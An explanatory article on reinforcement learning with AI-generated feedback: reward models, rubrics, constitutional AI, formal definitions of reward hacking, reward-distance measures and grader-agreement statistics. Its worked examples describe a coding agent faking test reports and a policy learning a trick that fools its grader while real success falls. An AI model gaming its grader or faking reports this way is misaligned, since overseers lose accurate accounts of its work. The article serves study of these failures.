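# Monitoring reinforcement-learning agents and the quality of AI-generated feedback, in simulation and in deployment

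## How AI systems came to grade the training of other AI systems

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, receives a number called the reward for each attempt, and changes to get higher rewards later. Developers use it to train robots and language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The reward can come from a formula, a game score or a person. In much of today's training it comes from another AI system, which scores answers, picks the better of two, or declares a task done. AI-generated feedback is cheap and fast, but it is sometimes wrong. Monitoring therefore covers both the behaviour of the system under training and the feedback that shapes that behaviour.

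### The training loop

The system being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule for choosing actions. In each situation, it assigns a probability to every possible next action. The policy takes an action and receives a reward, and an update then makes well-rewarded actions more probable and poorly rewarded ones less probable. This loop repeats many thousands of times. A policy that acts over many steps, for example by opening files, running programs and editing code before it submits a result, is called an agent.

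Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the loop with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and a thermometer is enough to compute the reward. The reward is harder to compute for text. A language model is essentially a table of probabilities for the next word or word fragment (a token). Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, in which "jumps" should be the most probable after "The quick brown fox". Each token can be treated as an action, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that many methods simplify by treating the whole response as a single action. The aim is then to maximize the average reward over prompts and responses.

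A simple rule can score a response when the task is a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. There is no such rule for a summary, a piece of medical advice or a refusal, so something has to judge the response. An AI system that does this is a grader, whether its makers call it a judge, a verifier or a reward model. Its score is only a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended objective. That objective is what the designers want, and usually nobody can measure it directly.

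Because the proxy is imperfect, developers normally restrain the policy from moving too far from where it began. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the policy now gives to a response y, and q(y) the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Then

KL = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

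where the sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose there are only two, a plain answer and a flattering one, and the reference model flatters 1% of the time. If training raises this to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61. A move from 50% to 90% comes to only 0.37. The measure grows fastest when the policy does often what the original model hardly ever did.

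Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as the average reward minus τ times this divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain that the penalty guards against reward hacking, such as a policy degenerating into gibberish because gibberish exploits a flaw in the reward function. But a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the grader gives flattery 1 point and the plain answer 0. Raising the probability of flattery from 1% to 50% increases the average reward by 0.49, while the penalty with τ at 0.1 is 0.16, so the change still improves the objective. The divergence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and would be the same 1.61 if the rare answer were the honest one.

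Many recent methods update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, a grader scores them all, and the method compares each score with the group's average. The update makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025).

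The original version of the method subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If a grader scores every answer two points too high, the resulting 11, 9, 9 and 7 become the same four values, so uniform leniency does not harm the update. Mistakes that favour one answer over another within the group do harm it, and someone checking the grader will not find them by looking at its average score.

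### Forms of AI feedback

The oldest form of AI feedback is the preference label. A labelling model receives a prompt and two responses and picks one. For example, if a user asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi, response A recommends an app, and response B explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, the label is "B". Developers then use a large set of these labels to train a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to any response. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that a labeller prefers B to A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of B minus the reward of A. If d is 2, the labeller prefers B about 88% of the time. Training finds the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. Because the formula uses only differences between rewards, a reward of 3.1 has no meaning by itself and can't be compared with a 3.1 from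 a different reward model.

A language model can also score outputs directly, with no reward model in between. The developer writes an instruction such as "grade from 1 to 10 how faithfully this summary reflects the article", and the score the model returns, such as 7, is used as the reward.

Rubrics break that single grade into parts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the grader's scores on separate criteria. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might be that the answer urges emergency care if the pain spreads (weight 5), asks about current medication (weight 3) and avoids jargon (weight 2). An answer that meets only the first and third criteria earns 7 out of 10. If the grader wrongly marks the medication criterion as met, the same answer earns 10, but the rubric at least makes it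 possible to trace the three points of false credit to that criterion.

For robots, the feedback is often a judgment of success or failure. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives camera images from the end of an attempt and a question such as "Is the red cup on the shelf?" The robot gets a reward of 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". The reward therefore depends on what the camera shows, and a cup that is about to slide off the edge may look just like one that will stay in place.

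### From human labels to constitutions and rubrics

The preference method began with human judges. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents to play Atari games by showing a person two short clips of play and asking which looked better. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) applied the same method to language models that follow instructions, and it became standard under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change. The annotator preferred the longer, hedged answer, but the label does not record whether this was because it was right, careful or long, so the reward model has to infer the reason.

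The term "human feedback" slightly overstates people's role, because they label only a sample of comparisons and a reward model then does the grading. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that the reward already came from an AI model and not from direct human oversight. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, changed where the labels came from. Earlier systems typically used tens of thousands of human preference labels. The team set out to train a harmless assistant with no human labels for harm, using only about ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution.

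In the first stage of the procedure, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a principle, and rewrote it. In the paper's example, the model recommends an app for getting into the neighbour's wifi, then notes that this is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, then writes a refusal that gives those reasons. The researchers repeated the rewriting several times with randomly drawn principles and trained a model on the final versions. In the second stage, this model produced pairs of responses, and an AI labeller answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better according to a given principle. The reward model was trained on a mix of these labels and human labels for helpfulness, so even this founding example of AI feedback relied partly on people.

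Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found the new ones less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human feedback. This is decent evidence, because people judged the finished assistants, whereas a machine had done the grading during training. However, the crowdworkers had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the new method aimed partly to make answers less evasive. The team had also tested beforehand whether language models could judge at all, using 438 comparisons for which the researchers themselves had decided the better answer. Larger models did better, and they improved further when they reasoned in writing before choosing, approaching the performance of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

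A constitution is the same for every prompt, which is a limitation when "good" means something different for a tax question and for a poem. From 2025, a line of work replaced or supplemented the general principles with a rubric for each prompt. Shan and Shao trace rubrics back to constitutions and describe the two as the same object at different levels of detail, except that a rubric's criteria are set after the prompt has been seen rather than before. In many of these systems a language model also writes the rubric, so AI systems do the task, write the marking criteria and apply them. In some, that model keeps revising the criteria as the policy improves. Shan and Shao warn that rubrics and policies that change together can form feedback loops in which the criteria drift.

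### Cost, noise and bias

The simplest reason for the spread of AI feedback is that training requires more scores than people can provide. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, which makes 9.2 million answers to score in a single pass. At thirty seconds per answer, one person would need about 38 working years. No budget for human labels covers that, and newer training methods tend to need even more scores. Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* of his course that model-written data made experiments cheaper and much quicker once it was good enough, which happened only with models of the GPT-4 class. AI feedback also makes the training objective easier to change. Bai and colleagues wanted to change it without collecting new human labels each time, and with a constitution, developers can edit a sentence and run the labeller again.

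Practitioners often say that human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased, and Lambert's textbook offers this as a rule of thumb. People disagree with each other and with themselves, but many of their errors are independent and cancel out. If five labellers each pick the better answer 75% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Suppose a single AI labeller is also right 90% of the time, but all its errors come from a preference for longer answers. Querying it five times gives the same verdict each time, and collecting more labels repeats the same kind of mistake. The two sets of labels look equally accurate on a benchmark, but they are not equivalent as training signals. Reinforcement learning is very good at finding such a bias, because it makes the answers that benefit from the bias more probable.

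Human raters can share biases too, so the rule of thumb is too favorable to them. Bai and colleagues report that the crowdworkers behind their earlier assistant had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that after an objectionable question the assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Training amplified the crowdworkers' shared bias, as it would have amplified a model's. AI labels are not perfectly consistent either. Shan and Shao note that the wording and layout of a rubric can shift the scores. It is probably more useful to separate errors that average out from those that do not than to separate human errors from AI errors. AI feedback has more errors that do not average out, mainly because a single model gives all the labels.

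### Where feedback arises, and who checks it

In training, a coding agent works on copies of software projects in an isolated computer, a grader scores each attempt, and the scores are used to update the agent's policy. In a test environment, the tasks may look much the same and the same grader may score them, but the scores are for people to read and are not used to update the policy. In deployment, or live use, the agent edits a customer's actual code. Feedback then comes from what the customer does (keeps the change, reverts it, complains, leaves), what happens to the software afterwards, and whatever a monitoring system flags.

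Training and testing allow different checks from live use. In training and testing, developers can freeze everything, run the same attempt through a second grader, or repeat a task a hundred times. This is safe because no real users are affected, but it also means the consequences are partly simulated. In live use the consequences are real, but nobody can rerun the same events with a different agent, and a customer who is content with a bad change still counts as satisfied.

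All three leave open the question of who checks the grader. A rising reward curve can't settle this, because reward rises both when the work improves and when the policy gets better at getting high scores from the grader. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that AI supervision can keep working if the supervisor's abilities grow in proportion to those of the system it supervises and the supervisor stays true to the intended goals. Neither condition is guaranteed. They also conceded that AI supervision further automates decisions and quite possibly obscures them. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges a small-scale version of the problem, noting that as training goes on, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Its remedy was to keep retraining the reward model on the policy's newest answers, with 10% older data mixed in, but the retrained model also has to be checked.

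## What it means for feedback to track an objective

Developers who retrain a reward model or swap one grader for another need to know whether training on the new feedback produces more of what they want. Feedback tracks an objective, for a given policy, if changes to the policy that raise the proxy reward also raise the objective. The definition specifies a policy because a grader can work well for a weak policy and fail for a stronger one that has found the grader's flaws.

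Nobody can observe whether feedback tracks an objective until training has happened. People instead check something easier, such as the grader's average score or how often it picks the better of two answers, and infer from it whether the feedback tracks the objective, but this inference is less reliable than it looks.

### Agreement, ranking and improvement

A grader agrees with the objective on average if its mean score over a set of outputs is close to their mean true quality. This is a weak property. If the true mean is 5.4, a grader that gives every answer 5.4 has it, but a policy can learn nothing from that grader. Correct ranking, which means giving the better of two outputs the higher score, is more useful. It doesn't require agreement on average, since a grader that is too lenient by the same amount on every output still ranks them perfectly. Tracking an objective means having a third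 property, improvement, which applies to policies rather than single outputs. Feedback has this property if average true quality is also higher when training has raised the average score.

Suppose a coding agent's answers to some task fall into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 20% | 9 | 9 |
| Partial solution | 50% | 6 | 6 |
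| Wrong solution | 29.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong solution with a faked test report | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

The mean true quality is 5.40 and the mean score is 5.41. The grader correctly orders about 99.8% of randomly drawn pairs of answers, counting two answers of the same kind as a correct tie. It does very well on both checks. But the policy with the highest possible score fakes the report every time, which gives it a score of 10 and a true quality of 1, down from 5.40 at the start.

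A test set could easily miss the flaw, because a random sample of 1,000 answers has a better than one in three chance of containing no fakes. But training at the scale of *DeepSeekMath*, with 9.2 million answers in a single pass, would produce about 9,200 fakes, and every one would receive the highest available score. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because with τ at 0.1 it subtracts only 0.69, while the score rises by 4.59.

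### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition of what goes wrong here. Take two reward functions, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

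J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of functions is hackable if some change of policy within the set raises the score under one function and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and optimising the proxy can never lower the score under the true objective.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Getting the rooms' relative values wrong can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead,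 the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

No safe cases remain once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy that omits the kitchen scores the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Language models are random in the same way because they sample their answers.

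The central theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they order every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. The simplest version of the proof uses policies that choose between two others at random once, at the start, and keep to that choice. Suppose two functions never conflict and neither gives all policies the same value. They then share a best policy and a worst one. A mixture that plays the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise rises continuously from the lowest value to the highest as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy π therefore has the same value as one such mixture under the first function, and as one under the second. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than π under one function and worse under the other, which is a conflict. The two mixtures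 must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two functions order all policies identically.

The theorem also covers the set of policies with nearly the highest proxy reward and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so restricting attention to either set doesn't help. Unhackable proxies that differ from the objective always exist for a finite list of policies, but training isn't limited to a finite list.

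The theorem rests on a definition that Skalse and colleagues themselves call arguably too strict. The definition treats a low score for good behaviour as just as serious as a high score for bad behaviour, although training mostly selects for high scores. For example, a reward function for washing dishes would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change. A hackable proxy also need not lead to actual hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The theorem does rule out certifying a grader as safe without specifying which policies the guarantee covers.

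Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build that restriction into the definition. They start from a base policy, for example the language model before reinforcement learning or a typical human driver. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Formally, with means and standard deviations taken under the base policy, the correlation

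r = E[ (proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy · (true − mean true)/σ_true ]

must be above zero. This excludes cases like the true reward with its sign flipped, which would also ruin a policy but was never a sensible proxy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is a less strict definition than that of Skalse and colleagues.

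In the coding example r is 0.99 at the start, and the optimised policy falls from 5.40 to 1, so it hacks the reward under this definition too. The same thing happens in a traffic simulation with less artificial numbers. A few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true objective is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves fast while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

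Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, and the correlation held under the base policy in all five. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
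| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Most of these environments came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits known failures but don't show how often correlated proxies fail in general. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. The researchers did not train on it because they found that it, too, could be hacked with enough optimisation.

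The more useful part of the paper is a lower bound on what happens to the true reward:

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

χ² measures the distance from the base policy. For single answers, it is the sum of p(y)²/q(y) over all answers, minus 1, where p is the new probability and q the old one. Suppose training on the coding task doubles the share of full solutions to 40%, at the expense of wrong ones, and leaves fakes at 0.1%. χ² is then 0.33, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.24 points, compared with an actual gain of 1.40. For the policy that always fakes, χ² is 999, and the bound permits a loss of 4.41 points, compared with an actual loss of 4.40. A correlation of 0.99 therefore justifies a good deal of optimisation among answers the base policy already gives often, but almost none towards an answer it gives one time in a thousand.

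When an agent acts over many steps, small deviations from the base policy can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still bring the patient to glucose levels that the base policy hardly ever reached. A KL penalty on individual actions left the true reward at −73.4 thousand, slightly below the base policy's. Penalising the χ² distance between the situations and actions that the two policies encounter raised it to −47.6 thousand.

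The main weakness is that computing r requires the true reward, which developers don't have, and a sample dominated by ordinary answers will always make r look better than it is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) partly addresses this by treating every true reward with the given correlation as possible and optimising for the worst of them, but someone still has to supply the correlation. The safe distance also depends on how much the grader has learned. In a simplified model, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a KL allowance that grows with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, so ten times as much data permits only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

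Using the base policy as the threshold also has a practical problem. Suppose true quality rises from 5.4 to 8 and then falls to 6 while the score keeps rising. By this definition, no reward hacking has occurred, because quality is still higher than at the start. But feedback stopped tracking the objective when quality reached 8, and someone monitoring the training run would want to know at that point.

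### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

The direct way to evaluate a reward function is to train a policy on it and look at the result. This takes a lot of computation and can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can reach three places, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should, so the reward looks fine. If A is closed off in deployment, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least.

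Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), measures a distance between two reward functions. It first removes differences that can't affect the best policy. A designer might give a robot a bonus for each step towards the goal and take the same bonus back for each step away. Such "potential shaping" changes the numbers a lot, but not which policy is optimal. EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′, with

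R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where γ is the weight on future rewards and S, A and S′ are random situations and actions. The additional terms cancel any shaping. When there is only one step and the future has no weight, the formula amounts to subtracting the average score for each prompt. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen collection of cases, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance √((1 − ρ)/2). That gives 0 for functions that match up to scale, about 0.71 for unrelated ones, and 1 for opposites.

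EPIC guarantees that if the distance between two reward functions is small, a policy that is optimal for one does nearly as well under the other as the best policy there. The guaranteed maximum loss includes a factor K, which is large when an optimal policy often does something that is rare in the coverage distribution. In the coding example, a coverage distribution with the four kinds of answer in their starting proportions gives a distance of only 0.06. However, the optimal policy for the grader produces only fakes, which are 0.1% of the coverage, so K is 1,000 and the guaranteed maximum loss is thousands of points on a ten-point scale. Weighting the four kinds equally gives a distance of 0.62.

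Gleave and colleagues deliberately built such a trap. In a maze, a reward they named Mirage was identical to the true one except near a single spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. Measured on the movements of a randomly acting agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a reward learned by ordinary regression. On an expert's movements, Mirage's distance was only 0.00005. Yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.5 for the regression reward and −5.2 for the true one. The distance rose to 0.40 only when it was measured on a mixture of random and expert movements. The mixture revealed the difference because it included movements in which the agent got round the wall and then strayed. It is much harder to specify an equivalent mixture for everything a coding agent might do.

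In the same experiments, an algorithm learned two rewards, each together with a policy. Those policies scored well in the maze (−5.4 and −5.1), but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored much worse (−27.3 and −30.7). Each reward seems to have been adequate for the movements of the policy it was learned with and poor for others, which is another reason to treat tracking as a relation between a grader and a policy.

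A later family of distances comes closer to measuring tracking itself. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC doesn't limit the worst-case loss, measured relative to the range of true reward available, and introduces distances that do. A policy change that doesn't lower the proxy reward can lower the true reward by at most a constant times that range times the distance, and some such change lowers it by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 situations and 4 actions, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the corresponding STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments are rough. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards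 was 0.90 instead of 0, and the estimate for opposite rewards was 1.71, though the ordering of the rewards was right.

All these distances need a true reward function to compare with. Essays, medical advice and software changes don't have one, and Gleave and colleagues concede that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other and trusting the larger clusters. This would catch a mistake peculiar to one of them, but not a bias toward long answers that they all share.

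### Why an accurate grader can teach badly

Feedback can raise the score while quality falls, but it can also fail to change the policy at all. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, and reward variance is how widely its scores spread over the answers the current policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on order, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no variance.

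Suppose a perfect ranker scores full, partial and wrong solutions 7.02, 7.01 and 7.00, and keeps the rest of its scale for answers that the policy almost never writes. The policy then gets nearly the same reward for almost every answer it writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the three kinds of solution are equally common, the variance is about 120,000 times smaller than it would be with scores of 9, 6 and 2, so the theorem's minimum training time is about 50 times longer, other things being equal.

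In the experiment, they trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters on five reward models of varying accuracy, on a stronger reward model that served as the ground truth, and on a version of that stronger model with the same rankings but scores squeezed closer together. The squeezed version was perfectly accurate because it kept the rankings, yet true reward rose significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so their signs are more informative than their exact values. The training method also subtracts an average score but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide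 by the spread of the scores. Dividing would widen the gap between scores such as 7.02 and 7.00, and amplify any noise in them, so the effect may well differ with GRPO.

Accuracy still matters. With long enough training on an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but this did not carry over into higher true reward. The best reward model depended on which language model was being trained.

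Choosing a grader by its accuracy on a standard test set can lead a developer to pick one that is less accurate on the policy's own answers. On one such test set, made up of existing answers by other systems, a reward model trained only on answers of that kind ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly, while one trained only on the policy's own answers ranked 63.0% correctly. On pairs written by the policy, the first model ranked 58.7% correctly and the second 66.0%.

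### "The grader is 95% accurate, so it is safe to optimise"

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The trusted labels on the test set are correct.
2. The grader agrees with 95% of them.
3. The answers that the policy writes during training resemble those in the test set.
4. So the grader will be right about 95% of the answers in training.
5. So a policy that earns more credit is solving more tasks.

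The test set may resemble the data the grader sees on the first day of training, but that resemblance doesn't last. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that a test set can only show how well the grader does on the data the set was drawn from, and that optimisation necessarily changes the data. The change is systematic, since training moves the policy towards behaviour that the grader overrates.

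Take 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of 30%, and a grader that credits 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. It credits 285 of the 300 good answers and 35 of the 700 bad ones. Of the 320 credited answers, 89% are good. (Even this depends on the difficulty of the tasks. With a true success rate of 5%, the same grader would credit as many bad answers as good ones.)

Now the policy learns a trick that always gets a bad answer credited, and uses it in 40% of its 700 bad answers. The grader credits all 280 of these, plus 21 of the other 420 bad answers. It still credits 285 good answers, but these are now only 49% of the 586 answers it credits.

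| Per 1,000 attempts | Before the trick | After the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good answers | 300 | 300 |
| Credited answers | 320 | 586 |
| Share of credited answers that are good | 89% | 49% |
| Accuracy on the old test set | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the policy's current answers | 95% | 68% |

Reward has risen from 32% to 59%, but the agent is no better at its job. The grader's accuracy on the old test set is the same as before, because neither the grader nor the test set has changed. This isn't yet reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, since true success hasn't dropped below its starting point.

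The policy will probably learn to use the trick even on tasks it can solve, because a good answer earns credit 95% of the time and the trick earns it every time. If the policy replaces 40% of its good answers with the trick, true success falls from 30% to 18%, while the share of attempts that earn credit rises from 58.6% to 59.2%. A developer watching the reward would see the curve almost flatten out, which usually looks like a run finishing well.

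The easiest way to catch the trick is to read answers that the current policy wrote and the grader credited. In a random sample of 50 such answers, a careful reader would expect to find five or six bad ones before the trick appears and about 26 afterward.

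## Measuring agreement with human judgement

A few hundred hand-labelled answers can show how often a grader is wrong and in which direction. Suppose people label 200 of a policy's answers as good or bad. A grader independently gives each answer a probability of being good, and passes those that get at least 0.5.

| Grader's probability | Grader's verdict | Answers | Good, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
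| 0.95 | pass | 100 | 90 |
| 0.70 | pass | 30 | 24 |
| 0.30 | fail | 20 | 4 |
| 0.05 | fail | 50 | 2 |
| All | | 200 | 120 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the grader and people give the same verdict. The grader passes 114 good answers and fails 64 bad ones, so it agrees with people on 178 of 200, or 89%.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

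The grader passes 65% of the answers, people accept 60%, and the two agree on 89%. If their judgements were independent, they would still agree on 0.65 · 0.60 + 0.35 · 0.40, or 53%, so κ is (0.89 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.77. A grader that passed everything would agree with people 60% of the time and have a κ of 0.

The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the grader passes, here 16 of 80, or 20%. The false-negative rate is the share of good answers that it fails, here 6 of 120, or 5%. Many papers instead report the complements, specificity (the share of bad answers that the grader fails, here 0.80) and sensitivity (the share of good answers that it passes, here 0.95). These rates are easier to compare across sets of tasks than agreement or kappa, which also depend on the share of answers that are good. If the grader keeps the same error rates on easier tasks, where 95% of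 answers are good, raw agreement rises to 94% and kappa falls to 0.55.

The remaining two statistics use the probabilities themselves. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size, between the grader's probability in each group and the share of answers that were good. The gaps in the table are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.01, which give an ECE of 0.053. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting good as 1 and bad as 0. For an answer with a probability of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.90 if the answer is bad and 0.0025 if it is good. The Brier score here is 0.098, and lower is better.

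ECE can be misleading when used alone. A grader that gives every answer a probability of 0.60 has an ECE of exactly 0 on this table, because 60% of the answers are good, but its scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Its Brier score is 0.24. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but does not use it to decide which of two graders is better.

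### Why false positives cost more in training

False positives and false negatives distort a report of average performance about equally, since each shifts the total by one answer. When the verdict is used as a reward, one kind of error does much more damage than the other.

When GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt and four are good, the update still favours good answers even if the grader wrongly fails one of them, because the other three score above the group's average. If all eight are bad, a perfect pass/fail grader gives eight zeros, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A grader with a specificity of 0.80 passes at least one of the eight bad answers 83% of the time, if its errors are independent, and the update then reinforces a bad answer. On tasks that the policy can't yet do, all of the learning signal from such a grader comes from false positives.

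False positives also multiply, because once a kind of bad answer passes, the policy writes more of it. A false negative makes the policy write fewer answers of the rejected kind, which usually matters less because there are other good answers to write. It does matter if the grader rejects a whole class of good work, such as correct but unusual proofs, or if good answers are so rare that the grader rejected the only one in the group.

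Someone would have to read the 16 bad answers in the table to find out whether they have something in common that the policy could learn to exploit, because the false-positive rate doesn't show this.

### When the human graders disagree

All these statistics treat the human verdict as the truth. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit, supposing that either people agree or a procedure fixed in advance has settled their disagreements.

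Suppose instead that each person is right about 90% of answers and that their mistakes are independent. Two people then agree on 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1, or 82%, of the answers. A perfect grader agrees with one person's labels only 90% of the time, and a grader that is right 90% of the time agrees with them 82% of the time. Those labels can't establish that a grader is 99% accurate. A grader that matched 97% of them would be suspicious, because it would have to reproduce at least seven in ten of the labeller's mistakes. With more labels per answer, a perfect grader can reach higher agreement, because the majority of three such people is right about 97% of the time.

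Majority voting works when labellers disagree by mistake, but some disagreement comes from different preferences. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, the majority label is always the short answer, and the data doesn't record what the other 40% wanted. A common extension of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model multiplies the difference in reward between two responses, d, by a reliability β for each labeller. When d is 1, a labeller with a β of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. But this model can only represent somebody with different tastes as a poor judge. Liu and colleagues also object that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

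They argue that the harder problem is deciding what to estimate: the average preference, the preferences of particular groups, those of each individual, or a compromise that is robust to conflict. No agreement statistic can resolve this, but developers can at least keep each person's labels instead of storing only the majority label. They can also ask some people to judge the same answers again a few weeks later, because people are more likely to reverse a careless judgement than one that reflects what they want.

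Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined a case in which it is hard to tell whether the grader or the labels are wrong. They used 160,800 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful response. They compared two small open-source reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained only on other preference data and one trained on these pairs as well. Training on the pairs raised agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%, so the model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. In 8% of pairs, only the model without this training agreed with people.

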